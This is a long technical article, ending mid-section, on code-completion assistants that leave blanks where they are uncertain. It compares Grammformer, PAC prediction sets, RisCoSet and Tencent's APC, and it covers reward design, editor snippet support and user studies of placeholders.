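Grammformer can expand code in any order, but this makes generation slower. A left-to-right model can reuse its earlier computation because the text so far never changes. Grammformer changes the middle of the text, so it has to process the whole sequence again after every expansion. This delay is a serious drawback for a tool that must keep up with someone typing.

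Public code doesn't have holes marking what was hard to predict, so Guo and colleagues had no ready-made examples to train the model on. They first trained the expander on ordinary C# and Python code, choosing the unfinished units at random. They then trained the selector with reinforcement learning, and finally trained both parts together. The reinforcement learning required a formula that could score a line with holes.

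### Scoring a line with holes

Guo and colleagues devised a score called RegexAcc, which treats each hole in a suggestion as a wildcard that matches any non-empty text. A suggestion that cannot match the correct code scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the number of tokens the model wrote, not counting holes, divided by the number of tokens in the correct code.

In one of the paper's examples, a program has just read its first command-line argument, and the developer wants this line next:

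```python
ID = sys.argv[2]
```

Grammformer suggested `[blank] = sys.argv[2]`. If punctuation counts as separate tokens, the correct line has eight tokens and the suggestion supplies seven, so it scores 7/8, or 0.875. An ordinary model suggested replacing some characters in the previous argument, which scores 0.

`discount = [blank]` scores 2/3, `discount = 0.90` scores 0, and a lone blank also scores 0 because it supplies no tokens. Near misses get no credit. The size of the blank doesn't matter as long as the text around it is right.

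Guo and colleagues tested Grammformer on 318,000 C# statements and 362,000 Python statements from public GitHub projects. They also trained an ordinary left-to-right model and a version of it that could end a suggestion early with a single hole.

| Model | C#: RegexAcc | C#: average tokens | Python: RegexAcc | Python: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary left-to-right | 0.42 | 7.1 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
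| Left-to-right, can stop early | 0.45 | 5.3 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Grammformer | 0.47 | 7.5 | 0.21 | 6.1 |

A line with holes gets partial credit, so the increase from 0.42 to 0.47 does not mean that five more lines in every hundred were fully correct. Stopping early achieved most of the gain in both languages, but with much shorter suggestions. Grammformer's main advantage over that simpler method is that it can continue after the uncertain part, which matters most when that part is in the middle of a line. In the discount example, stopping after the equals sign would work just as well.

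A version of Grammformer that had to fill every hole scored 0.42 in C#, the same as the ordinary model, so the improvement in Grammformer's first suggestion came from being able to leave gaps. Another version, which stopped at a fixed probability cut-off, scored 0.45 and wrote 5.8 tokens on average, so a learned selector did better than the cut-off here too.

All these models were small by current standards, and no developer used the suggestions. Guo and colleagues also found that Grammformer sometimes left unnecessary holes where the ordinary model wrote complete code.

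### Why rewarding RegexAcc alone shortens suggestions

Grammformer's training reward was the average of RegexAcc and ROUGE, which measures how much two texts overlap. For ROUGE, the researchers deleted the holes before comparing the suggestion with the correct code, so a suggestion with a wrong guess still got credit for the rest of the line.

The running example shows how the choice of reward affects the model's caution. If ROUGE counts single tokens, `discount = [blank]` scores 0.80 and the wrong guess `discount = 0.90` scores 0.67. A right guess scores 1 on both measures. The last column of the table, calculated from these scores, shows how likely a guess must be to be right before it scores higher than a blank on average. The other figures are the paper's results for C#.

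| Training reward | RegexAcc | ROUGE | Average tokens | Discount line: leave a blank below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE alone | 0.42 | 78.2 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two | 0.47 | 77.4 | 7.5 | 0.60 |
| RegexAcc alone | 0.51 | 70.8 | 5.8 | 0.67 |

With RegexAcc alone, one wrong token gives the whole line a score of zero, so a guess needs to be more certain in a longer line to be worth making. In the eight-token line above, leaving one token blank is better unless the guess is more than 87.5% likely to be right. Guo and colleagues add that so many zeros give the model little to learn from, which also makes it less likely to expand anything.

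These thresholds come from the scoring formula, not from how long a developer takes to fill a blank. With the earlier timings of 3 seconds for a blank and 5 for a correction, the threshold was 0.40 regardless of line length. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for studies with people to find a better reward.

### Partial programs with a statistical guarantee

*PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) presents a method that, unlike Grammformer, comes with a guarantee about how often its code will fit what the developer wants. The user chooses an error rate, such as 15%, and the method leaves enough holes for the right program to fit at least 85% of the time. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the 15%, and "probably" to a small chance that the guarantee fails because the method chose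 its setting by luck.

The method starts with a complete program from an ordinary model and removes branches of its syntax tree, leaving holes. To decide how much to remove, it adds up −ln p for the remaining code, where p is the model's probability for each piece. In `discount = 0.90`, the equals sign contributes 0.02 and `0.90` contributes 0.92. If the limit is 0.5, the method must remove `0.90`. For a given limit, an optimiser finds the smallest removal that brings the total below the limit and leaves no more than a set number of holes.

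Calibration determines the limit:

1. Collect examples for which the right program is known, and have the model write its own version of each.
2. Remove branches from the model's versions under many different limits.
3. For each limit, count the misses, meaning the examples where no way of filling the holes would produce the right program.
4. Choose the loosest limit with few enough misses, because it keeps the most code.

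The share of misses allowed in the calibration examples must be lower than the chosen error rate, because a limit with a true error rate above 15% could still produce only 12 or 13 misses in 100 examples by luck. Khakhar and colleagues allow a 1% chance of accepting such a limit, so their formula allows at most 6 misses in 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, it allows misses in about 12% of them, so more calibration data means fewer unnecessary holes.

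They tested the method on database queries in SQL, using a model called PICARD, and on Python, using OpenAI's Codex. At an allowed error of 15%, it removed about 45% of the tree's nodes in SQL and 55% in Python. A simpler method that repeatedly removed the least likely piece cut about 55% in SQL and 65% in Python.

The models' first answers were already right about 70% of the time in SQL and 74% in Python, and raising this to a guaranteed 85% meant discarding roughly half the code on average. The researchers attribute much of the loss to the models' own errors, so a better model should keep more code. But the method also removes a lot of correct code, because token probabilities are a weak guide to where the errors are.

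A system can also meet the guarantee with useless suggestions, because a program that consists of one large hole contains every possible answer and so never misses. The 85% rate is an average over many tasks, so any particular suggestion may have a higher or lower chance of fitting.

Allowing two or three holes instead of one made little difference. Khakhar and colleagues suggest that most errors are confined to one place, though they say this needs more analysis. APC's suggestions averaged 1.34 placeholders in live use, which is consistent with this.

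Because the model writes the whole program first, the remaining code can still depend on a guess that was removed. Removing complete branches reduces this problem. For example, the method can remove all of `settings.get("discount")`, but it might leave a later line that also uses `settings`.

### Accepting more than one right program

Khakhar and colleagues compare the model's code with a single reference program, so a correct loop counts as an error if the reference uses a different construction. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* with a method called RisCoSet. During calibration, they have the model write 20 more programs for each task and run tests to find the correct ones. A partial program then succeeds if filling in its placeholders can produce any of the correct programs.

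They also drop a restriction that Khakhar and colleagues needed for their proof. In that earlier method, a stricter limit could only remove more code, so a branch removed under a loose limit had to stay removed under stricter ones. Without this restriction, the optimiser can choose the best single hole for each limit separately.

At an allowed error of 15%, RisCoSet removed 24.5% less code than the best competing method on one set of Python problems and 20.3% less on another. It can still remove so much that few developers would want the suggestion. In a test of a version that skips some of the program runs to save computation, a guarantee of 85.5% required removing 71.8% of the nodes, while a guarantee of 72% required removing 27.8%.

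The optimisation may also be too slow for suggestions at the cursor. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 24 seconds per program, although that is a limit, not a typical time.

Some related methods provide a guarantee by withholding the whole program when it is too uncertain. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), which presents one such method, states that later tasks must resemble the ones used for calibration, an assumption that matters for all such guarantees. A company that calibrates on public exercises therefore has no guarantee for its own payment code. It would need its own examples with known answers, and for values like the discount, those answers would have to come from what developers finally typed.

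### How APC turns edit logs into examples

Zhu and colleagues use such records to teach the model directly. Each example pairs a suggestion with the developer's final code. If the two are identical, the example teaches the model to write concrete code. Otherwise, the researchers align them token by token and put a placeholder wherever they differ. For example, `discount = 0.90` and `discount = 0.85` become the training target `discount = [blank]`.

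They discard examples in which placeholders would make up more than a third of the tokens. This removes cases where the developer wrote something quite different, so the model trains mostly on suggestions with a sound structure and a few wrong details. The discount line stays in because one of its three tokens is a placeholder, which is exactly a third.

The final training set has 5,000 concrete examples and 10,000 with placeholders. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce these targets. The placeholder is another token, so the model can write it and continue in a single pass, without a parser or an optimiser. This makes APC much easier to fit into an existing completion service than the tree-based methods.

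Because APC doesn't use a parser, it can also leave a blank inside a unit of code. In the web address `'/[blank]'`, it keeps the quotation marks and the slash, whereas a method that removes whole branches of the syntax tree would normally have to remove the entire string. But a blank can also begin in an awkward place, as in `discount = 0.[blank]`, if the model splits numbers into smaller tokens.

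A more basic limitation is that the placeholders mark the mistakes of whichever model produced the logged suggestions. Zhu and colleagues used the examples to train eleven models with 1.5 to 15 billion parameters. A large model may be able to predict a function name that the logged model got wrong, but it is still trained to leave a blank there. The examples therefore become outdated for gaps that a better model can fill, though this hardly matters for the discount, because no model could have inferred the figure.

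### The reward in APC

In the second stage, the model writes several suggestions for the same place, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The score starts from edit similarity and subtracts a penalty for two kinds of character. Wrong characters are in the suggestion but not in the target, and missing characters are in the target but not in the suggestion. Placeholders count towards similarity as one character each, but not as wrong or missing. If x is the number of characters that count, the penalty is

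f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.1x).

A mistake of four characters gets a penalty of 0.29, one of ten gets 0.50 and one of forty gets 0.80. The penalty approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a very long mistake gets only a slightly higher penalty than a long one.

The paper describes four cases:

- An exact match earns 1.
- A suggestion with a placeholder and no wrong characters earns its similarity minus f(missing).
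- A suggestion with both a placeholder and wrong characters earns its similarity minus f(wrong + missing).
- A concrete suggestion that is not an exact match also earns its similarity minus f(wrong + missing).

Zhu and colleagues describe a placeholder combined with wrong code as the worst case. But they set the weights for wrong and missing characters both to 1, so all four cases follow the same formula. A suggestion with a placeholder and four wrong characters gets the same penalty as one with four wrong characters and no placeholder. The paper also sets a minimum reward of −1, which has no effect because the formula never gives a value that low.

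The next table applies the formula to the running example, with `discount = [blank]` as the target.

| Suggestion | Similarity | Wrong characters | Missing characters | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `discount = [blank]` | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `discount = ` and nothing more | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| `discount = 0.[blank]` | 0.92 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 |
| `discount = 0.90` | 0.81 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| `discount = 0.85` | 0.81 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
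| `[blank]` | 0.15 | 0 | 11 | −0.37 |

The completion with the wrong guess gets a reward of 22/27 − (1 − 1/1.4), or about 0.53. The one with a placeholder gets almost twice that. A completion that is only a placeholder gets a negative reward, so the model can't score well by leaving everything to the developer.

Two of the other rows are less reassuring. Stopping after the equals sign scores 0.96, although it leaves no marker for the developer to jump to. The missing marker does no harm at the end of a line, but an unmarked gap in the middle of a function call is easy to miss. The line the developer wanted, `discount = 0.85`, scores no higher than the wrong guess because the target no longer contains the developer's figure.

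If the target were the developer's finished line, the ranking would change:

| Suggestion | Reward if the target is `discount = [blank]` | Reward if the target is `discount = 0.85` |
|---|---|---|
| `discount = [blank]` | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| `discount = 0.90` | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| `discount = 0.85` | 0.53 | 1.00 |

When the target is the finished line, the wrong discount gets a slightly higher reward than the blank, so the preference for placeholders comes from the targets. The reward formula does not include the effort of filling a blank or the effort of correcting a guess, even though the paper's theory is about the ratio between them.

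The effective threshold instead depends on how often the logged model was right. Suppose it guessed a certain kind of value correctly half the time. Half the targets would then contain its guess and half a blank. A new model would score 1 in half the cases and 0.53 in the other half, whether it always made the same guess or always left a blank. The break-even point for this line is therefore 0.50, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 from the paper's own cost estimates.

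The mix of training examples also moves the break-even point. If the logs contained equal numbers of matching and mismatched suggestions, keeping twice as many mismatched ones would raise the break-even point from one half to two thirds. A more cautious model may be desirable, since checking time and missed errors also justify a higher threshold. But a team that copies the 5,000 and 10,000 split is also setting how cautious its model will be, even if it doesn't intend to.

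Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that counting characters may not reflect how serious an error is, for example when comparing faulty logic with a missing parenthesis. A team could address this by penalizing wrong values more heavily when they would cause no error message, but it would first have to identify those values in the logs.

### What a mismatch in the log means

All of APC's training assumes that the model should have left a blank wherever the final code differs from its suggestion, but the log does not record why the developer made the change.

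| What happened | Suggestion | Final code | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guessed the wrong figure | `discount = 0.90` | `discount = 0.85` | `discount = [blank]` |
| The shop changed its discount an hour later | `discount = 0.90` | `discount = 0.85` | `discount = [blank]` |
| The developer preferred another name | `discount = 0.90` | `member_rate = 0.90` | `[blank] = 0.90` |
| The developer missed the wrong figure | `discount = 0.90` | `discount = 0.90` | `discount = 0.90` |

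In the second row, the model's guess was right at the time, but the blank is still reasonable because a figure that changes that easily is a poor candidate for guessing. The third row is more harmful because it trains the model to leave a blank where any sensible name would have worked, and to write the figure in full. The last row trains the model to repeat an error that nobody noticed.

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, provide some evidence on how common the different kinds of edit are. They collected 53,600 pairs of code before and after an edit, all from completions that 1,141 developers had accepted in VS Code. A language model then sorted the edited versions by purpose:

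| Purpose of the edit | Share of edited versions |
|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% |
| Improving quality, such as fixing syntax or adding comments | 14% |
| Customising, such as changing a value or renaming a variable | 10% |
| Removing the completion | 9% |

Changing the discount would count as customising, which makes up only a tenth of the total. That group also includes renaming variables, so the share of edits that a well-placed blank could have replaced may be even smaller. But some changes to what the code does might involve only one wrong condition, which a blank could also have covered.

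These percentages count saved versions of the code, and a developer who kept working on one completion contributed many versions. The median record ran for almost 50 minutes, so much of the later editing is probably ordinary development rather than correction. The suggestions came from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Tencent's logs may look different, but they presumably contain the same kinds of edit.

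APC's limit of one third excludes some rewritten logic, because such rewrites usually change more than a third of a short suggestion. It does not exclude renamed variables. A time limit would help to exclude changes of mind, and about 15 minutes after acceptance seems a natural choice because the number of edits falls steeply at that point in the data from Liang and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues do not give a time limit for the final code.

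Their annotators checked the placeholders in the test examples but not in the training examples. A large company could afford to review 10,000 short examples, and even a sample of a few hundred would show what proportion of the placeholders are really about renaming or style.

### Cleaning the examples automatically

Other teams that train on developers' edits filter their data more heavily. *NES* (2025), a system that predicts a developer's next edit, checks whether each recorded edit is related to the ones before it. If it isn't, the example trains the model to suggest nothing, because nobody could have predicted that edit from the earlier ones. An APC team could similarly check whether the code around each mismatch determined the right answer. If it did, the target should contain that answer instead of a blank.

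*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a language model that judges training examples against 14 criteria, including correctness, necessity and fit with the developer's intent. When an example has a known fault, such as code inserted in the wrong place, a language model rewrites it until it passes a check. The judge later uses the same criteria to score the editing model's output during reinforcement learning.

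A language model may be less reliable at telling a correction from a change of mind. Liang and colleagues gave models a completion and the developer's first edit and asked for the final code. On 15 problems written for the test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 0.71 out of 1. In 71% of their errors, frontier models undid the developer's edit. A model judging edits with the same tendency might decide that the original suggestion was right and the developer's change unnecessary. But its task would be easier than the one in this test, because it could see the final code.

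### A product that rewards complete suggestions

Microsoft took nearly the opposite approach when training its new Copilot model. When it tried replacing its separate completion model with one model for both completions and edits elsewhere in the file, accepted suggestions per user fell by about 22%, and the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by about 19%. The team suspected that some suggestions were too short, and that developers accepted a promising start, then rewrote or removed it when the rest was missing.

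In response, it added 908 examples in which a language model had expanded incomplete suggestions, and used each one ten times. It also added a separate judge of completeness to the reward. If the judge finds a completion less complete than the reference answer, the whole reward becomes 0. Incomplete completions include a function without its body, a test without its final check, and an unfinished list of arguments.

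Training this way would give a model little incentive to write `discount = [blank]`, since the reference answer contains a figure. A blank and a wrong guess could both earn 0, but guessing has some chance of producing the right figure. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess in common benchmarks.

The report shows that adding placeholders to an existing product is difficult in practice, because the team would have to change the reward, the reference answers and any measure that treats more accepted text as better. It is not evidence that placeholders fail, since the incomplete suggestions did not mark what was missing or take the developer there. It also does not isolate the effect of the completeness judge, which was introduced together with new training data and changes to the editor.

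### What is available to build on

Tencent has used APC with real users, and its online comparison included about 600,000 interactions with the placeholder model. The paper links to the public models it started from, but not to the trained versions, logs or code. Another team could reproduce the alignment and the reward from the description because both are simple, but it would need its own record of suggestions and final code.

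Liang and colleagues say they will release their dataset when a venue accepts the paper. It covers only accepted completions, so it would not include rejected suggestions that developers then retyped almost exactly, which were the other half of Tencent's evidence. Khakhar and colleagues have published the code for their partial programs. Much other recent work on holes in code has a different aim. In *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), for example, templates contain holes that specify what kind of code belongs there, but the model fills them before anyone sees the result.

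## Showing and filling placeholders in the editor

When a model writes `discount = [blank]`, the editor has to show the gap, put the cursor in it and turn whatever the developer types into ordinary code. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that APC's usefulness depends heavily on editors that let developers jump straight to each blank with the Tab key.

### From preview to finished code

Most editors can already show and fill placeholders using snippets, which are templates with numbered stops for the cursor. *Snippet Syntax* describes the notation used in the Language Server Protocol, a standard that lets editors exchange information with programs that analyse code. In this notation, `$1` and `$2` are the first and second stops, `${1:path}` is a stop that already contains the word `path`, and `$0` is where the cursor finishes.

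APC's model writes the same reserved character for every blank, so software in the editor has to turn each one into a numbered stop. The web address from Zhu and colleagues' example could become:

```
@approval_bp.route('/${1:path}', methods=['${2:method}'])$0
```

Suppose the developer wants the address `/applications` and the request type `GET`:

1. The editor previews the line in dimmed text, with `path` and `method` in the gaps.
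2. The developer presses Tab to accept. The editor inserts the line and selects `path`.
3. The developer types `applications`, which replaces the selected word.
4. Tab selects `method`, and the developer types `GET`.
5. Tab moves the cursor to the end of the line, which ends the sequence.

The preview is the weakest step because it can make a placeholder look like finished code. According to Visual Studio Code's *VS Code API*, the editor uses the same text for the preview and the accepted code, and an inline suggestion has no property for styling one part differently. The word `path` therefore looks like a real address. An unlabelled tab stop is worse, because the preview shows `'/'`, a valid address, with no hint that anything is missing. A label that nobody would mistake for code, such as `PATH?`, would reduce the problem.

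Developers who type over the preview instead of accepting it can also lose the rest of the suggested line. VS Code shows an inline suggestion only while the text it would replace matches the beginning of the suggestion. If the developer types `'/ap`, the text no longer matches `'/path`, and the preview disappears unless the assistant sends a new one. Placeholders therefore work best if the developer accepts the suggestion first and fills them in afterwards.

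Tab also both accepts suggestions and moves between stops. According to an answer on the forum page *vscode how to make text after snippet not selected*, VS Code's code suggestions do not work inside a snippet until the developer presses Escape. The discussion dates from around 2021, so newer versions may behave differently, but a team adding placeholders should test this case.

### Keystrokes with and without automatic navigation

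Automatic navigation saves only one keystroke in the running example. The blank is at the end of the line, where the cursor would be anyway, so without navigation the developer only has to delete the marker before typing. Navigation matters much more for the web address, which has two blanks in the middle of the line. The table assumes that the marker is one character long and that the developer finishes at the end of the line.

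| Line and method | Characters typed | Cursor moves | Other keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, automatic navigation | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Discount, no navigation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Web address, automatic navigation | 15 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Web address, mouse | 15 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Web address, arrow keys | 15 | 20 | 3 | 38 |

Typing the whole address line by hand takes 52 keystrokes. Placeholders still save some typing without automatic navigation, but a developer who moves between them with the arrow keys loses more than half of the saving. The total with a mouse is close to the total with automatic navigation, but it includes two precise clicks, and moving a hand to the mouse and back takes longer than pressing Tab.

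The count of 5 keystrokes for the discount also depends on how the assistant numbers the tab stop. According to the Visual Studio Code snippet guide, `$0` always comes last and ends the sequence as soon as the cursor reaches it. If the assistant writes `discount = $0`, the developer can type the value and carry on, whereas with `$1` the sequence is still active after the value and takes another key to leave.

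### What inline suggestions support today

Editors have long offered snippets in the completion menus they show at the cursor. Several editors now also accept snippets in inline suggestions, which language models usually write.

| Editor or standard | What an inline suggestion can contain |
|---|---|
| VS Code | Plain text or a snippet |
| Eclipse Theia 1.72.1 | Plain text or a snippet |
| Language Server Protocol 3.18 | Plain text or a snippet |
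| JupyterLab | Plain text only |

The entry for Theia, a framework for building editors, comes from Eclipse Theia's *Theia API Documentation v1.72.1*, and the protocol's entry from *Interface InlineCompletionItem*. JupyterLab, a popular editor for data analysis, allows only a string of text in its *Interface IInlineCompletionItemAlpha*, so an assistant there would need its own code for moving between blanks.

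A team building for VS Code can therefore offer basic placeholders without changing the editor. The documentation does not show whether any commercial assistant sends snippets this way.

### Holes that keep a program analysable

Snippet stops are a feature of the editor, not the programming language. If the developer leaves an empty stop after `discount =`, the line is a syntax error, and the tools that find definitions or report type mistakes may also fail on the code around it. *Syntactic Completions with Material Obligations* (Moon, Blinn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of five lines of unfinished code in which a simple parser that skips past errors drops the first four. A type checker would then report variables defined in those lines as undefined, although a human reader can see their definitions.

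Holes avoid this by being part of the grammar. The team built an editor called tall tylr, which adds a hole wherever the grammar requires something that is missing. They demonstrate it with Hazel, a research language similar to OCaml. If a developer types `2 +`, a hole appears on the right for the missing number. Deleting the plus sign from `2 + 3` leaves a hole for an operator between the numbers. Missing keywords and brackets appear as faint "ghosts", which the developer can accept with Tab or type over. When several repairs are possible, the editor chooses the one that needs the fewest additions, counting more disruptive additions more heavily. The researchers prove that their parsing method can complete any input this way, so the editor always has a complete structure to analyse.

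Each hole in tall tylr also has a grammatical category, such as expression or type, which the editor shows by colour. A typed hole is more specific because it has the data type that the surrounding code requires. In `total = price * [hole]`, for example, a type checker could infer that the hole must be a number and continue checking the rest of the program. It would report an error if a developer filled the hole with text, but not if they typed 0.15 instead of 0.85.

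### Markers drawn as text fields

Most widely used languages have no holes in their grammar, but an editor can get a similar effect by storing the blank as a name that the language already accepts. Beckmann, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *Structures for Tools, Text for Users*, do this with HybridSE, a system for adding graphical tools to ordinary text editors. The running example would look like this in the file:

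```python
discount = __VI_PLACEHOLDER_member_rate
```

HybridSE hides the marker and draws a text field labeled "member rate". When the developer starts typing, the new text replaces the field. The marker is a valid name, so the parser can read the file even before the developer fills in the field. The placeholder tool is only 36 lines of code, but it relies on the rest of HybridSE to keep track of the program's structure.

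This method works only where the grammar allows a name. For example, Beckmann and colleagues note that a placeholder could not stand for Java's optional keyword `public`. Their tool also looks only for names, so it would not draw a field inside quotation marks, as in APC's `'/[blank]'`. An assistant would have to leave the whole string blank, and the developer would have to retype the quotation marks and the slash.

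The editor must also be able to draw a text field in the middle of a line. The main version of HybridSE runs in CodeMirror, an editor for web pages. Beckmann and colleagues judge that JetBrains editors are extensible enough to support it, but that VS Code itself would have to be changed. Another developer who opened the file in an editor without HybridSE would see the long marker name.

Beckmann and colleagues have not yet run a user study, but in their own use they found the warning about invalid edits obtrusive. HybridSE also cannot detect when a developer means to delete a tool. If a developer selects several lines that include a protected element and presses Backspace, HybridSE treats the deletion as a possible mistake and prompts them to apply or undo it. Since the placeholder tool protects its marker, deleting a line with an unfilled placeholder would presumably trigger the same warning.

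### A user study of placeholders from grammar

Moon and colleagues recruited nine people through social media to test tall tylr and paid each $25 for a one-hour remote session. The participants had programmed for 13 years on average, including 6 years in functional languages such as OCaml. They watched introductory videos, practised once, and then worked through nine tasks. Three involved copying new code into the editor and six involved modifying existing code, for example by rearranging steps or removing repetition. The researchers recorded the participants' screens, asked for comments after each task and sent a survey at the end.

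The grammar, not a model's uncertainty, determined where placeholders appeared in this study. A placeholder appeared whenever the code was structurally incomplete, even if the missing part was obvious, but none would have appeared for a wrong but valid discount. The study is therefore evidence about how people see and handle placeholders in code, not about whether a model puts them in the right places.

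| Response, at least "somewhat" | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|
| The editor was easy to use | 8 |
| Placeholders helped while writing code | 7 |
| Would like to use such an editor frequently | 6 |
| Placeholders got in the way while modifying code | 5 |
| The editor was mentally demanding | 4 |

About half the participants also found the placeholders visually distracting and hard to understand.

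Placeholders were most helpful when people wrote from left to right. One participant liked having to remember only the first word of a construct because the editor supplied the rest. When people modified code, it often went through several broken states, and the editor marked each one. In one task, participants had to change how a function's type listed its inputs. Three of them edited the line from left to right, and halfway through, it contained a hole for a missing type, a ghost bracket and a hole for a missing operator. All three finished the task, but some first tried to delete the markers and couldn't.

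At least five participants tried to delete ghosts directly, although the introductory video had warned them that this would not work. To remove a ghost, they had to type the missing bracket where they wanted it. One participant felt the placeholders were "there to help the computer, not me". A leftover ghost could also affect a later edit. When one participant cut code from elsewhere in the program, the editor matched a leftover ghost to a different keyword, which moved an existing function into the wrong place.

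The sample was small and drawn from people already interested in unusual programming tools. The language was new to them and the prototype had bugs, one of which sometimes prevented the editor from removing ghosts. The study did not compare the prototype with an ordinary editor, so it could not measure whether placeholders saved time. Moon and colleagues suspect that the word "placeholder" also caused trouble, because some participants expected something easier to dismiss.

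A model's blanks are probably less intrusive, since they appear only in a suggestion that the developer can ignore. But once the developer accepts the suggestion, the blanks can cause the same frustration. Developers should be able to delete a blank with one key, and the editor should not put it back. An assistant could also leave fewer blanks when someone is modifying existing code, where programmers already accept few suggestions of any kind.

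### How large and how many

A blank should usually cover a whole value, because a partial one such as `discount = 0.[blank]` helps only if the developer wants a number below 1. A smaller blank makes more sense inside a string. For example, a web address in this kind of code will almost certainly start with a slash, so the completion can include the slash and leave the rest blank. Two adjacent blanks should become one, because each extra blank takes another press of Tab.

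Snippets also allow one stop inside another, which lets the developer choose the size:

```
@approval_bp.route('/${1:path}'${2:, methods=['${3:method}']})$0
```

After filling in the address, the developer presses Tab and the editor selects the entire `methods` argument. Pressing Delete removes it, while pressing Tab again moves to the request type inside it. This is useful when it is uncertain whether an optional argument belongs in the call, but developers who want to keep the argument have to press an extra key.

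In live use, APC's suggestions averaged 1.34 placeholders and about one and a half lines. If the 1.34 figure includes suggestions without placeholders, those with placeholders averaged more. In the test set, the average was 1.16, and every example needed at least one placeholder, so at most 16% needed more than one. One or two placeholders in a short suggestion seem manageable, but nobody has compared different numbers of placeholders in otherwise identical suggestions.

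If the model leaves a variable's name open and uses the variable three times, all three tab stops can have the same number, and the editor fills them together as the developer types. APC's marker does not support this because every blank looks the same, whether or not the blanks should contain the same text.

### Labels and candidate values

A placeholder's label can give some of the information that a guess would have given. For example, the label `price_multiplier` makes it clearer that the developer should type 0.85 for 15% off, not 0.15. A label with only the data type would be less useful here, because 0.85 and 0.15 are both decimal numbers.

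APC does not write labels. Its training examples show where a blank belongs but not how to describe it. The editor could label a blank in a function call with the parameter's name, which language tools often already have. For the discount, a model would have to write the label, and a misleading label could cause the same kind of mistake as a misleading value.

Snippets can also offer a list of choices:

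```
discount = ${1|0.90,0.80,0.85,0.95|}
```

If the first choice is already highlighted, picking `0.85` takes four keystrokes, including the Tab to accept, only one fewer than typing it. The list also shows the developer three wrong figures, one of which they might pick without checking. A list is more useful for long function names, which developers often recognise but cannot recall, especially if the assistant has checked that each function exists in the project.

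When a developer explicitly asks for suggestions in VS Code, an extension can return several to cycle through. For a value like the discount, it could show `discount = [blank]` first and `discount = 0.90` second, so developers who want the model's guess can still see it.

### When a developer leaves a blank unfilled

A developer may press Escape, answer a message and forget to fill the placeholder. The result depends on what the editor left in the file, as the table shows for Python.

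| Text left in the file | After `discount =` | Inside the quotes of `'/[blank]'` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The file does not run | The program uses `/` as the address |
| The label `rate` or `path` | Error at that line, unless the name exists | The program uses `/path` |
| A HybridSE marker | Error at that line | The program uses the marker as part of the address |
| APC's reserved character | The file does not run | The program uses the character as part of the address |

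For the discount, an error is better than a wrong price. But if the whole file does not run, the developer cannot test anything else in it until they know the figure. An undefined name is less disruptive because Python stops only when it reaches that line, but it is also riskier because a line that runs only for VIP customers might not fail until the shop is open. In a compiled language such as Java, the compiler would normally report the undefined name before the program runs.

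Inside a string, none of the four choices causes an immediate error. Ordinary label words are the most dangerous, because `/path` looks like a deliberate address and it would be hard to search for every word that might be a leftover label. A distinctive marker is easier to find. The editor could list all unfilled blanks, and an automatic check could block code from the shared project while any remain. The check would also catch stubs left by coding agents if they used the same marker. The developer could then keep testing the rest of the checkout code while waiting for someone to confirm the discount.

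## When silence, a question or finished code serves better

An assistant that doesn't know the shop's discount can do more than write `discount = 0.90` or leave a blank. It can show nothing, stop after the equals sign, list several figures, search the project, ask the developer, or write a figure and say that it is an assumption. The best choice depends mostly on where the missing figure is and whether anyone is there to supply it. A developer is watching when an assistant completes code at the cursor, but the assistant has only a moment to respond, while a coding agent has plenty of time but its user may be away.

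### Showing nothing

Silence makes sense when the assistant cannot predict even the structure of the next line. In *Don't Complete It!*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise such cases from the prompt alone, before running the completion model, which also saves computing power. They found four patterns in prompts that led to unhelpful completions. In each, the prompt lacked necessary information, so a more accurate model would not have helped.

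Their estimator turned away 20% of requests, and 97.4% of those would have produced an unhelpful completion. If developers would reject 70% of completions, the rate Sun and colleagues give for GitHub Copilot, then for every 1,000 requests the estimator would prevent about 195 of the 700 unhelpful completions and lose about 5 of the 300 useful ones. The models behind these figures are old, but the finding about missing information should still hold.

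Other filters predict whether a particular developer will accept a suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* analyses 66,329 interactions from a large technology company and uses them to train a filter called CSAP. On a balanced test set, CSAP was right 92.2% of the time. The paper's comparisons imply that the company's existing filter was right about 38% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

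CSAP's most important inputs were the editor version, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for the model version, and how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions. Neither depends on the suggested line. CSAP could therefore correctly predict that a developer will reject `discount = 0.90` without any evidence that the figure is wrong. Such a prediction is useful for deciding when to show nothing, but not where to leave a blank. The filter might also hide good suggestions from a developer who has just rejected a run of bad ones.

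Accepted suggestions also tended to come after longer gaps, and several developers at the company said they rejected suggestions that appeared too often because the interruptions broke their concentration. A placeholder would interrupt them just as much.

Cursor trained its completion model, Tab, to stay silent on its own when a suggestion had less than a 25% chance of acceptance, using the reward described earlier. According to Jackson and colleagues, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If developers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Some of the improvement may come from better suggestions rather than from withholding bad ones, but developers apparently lost very little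 by seeing fewer suggestions.

### What silence loses

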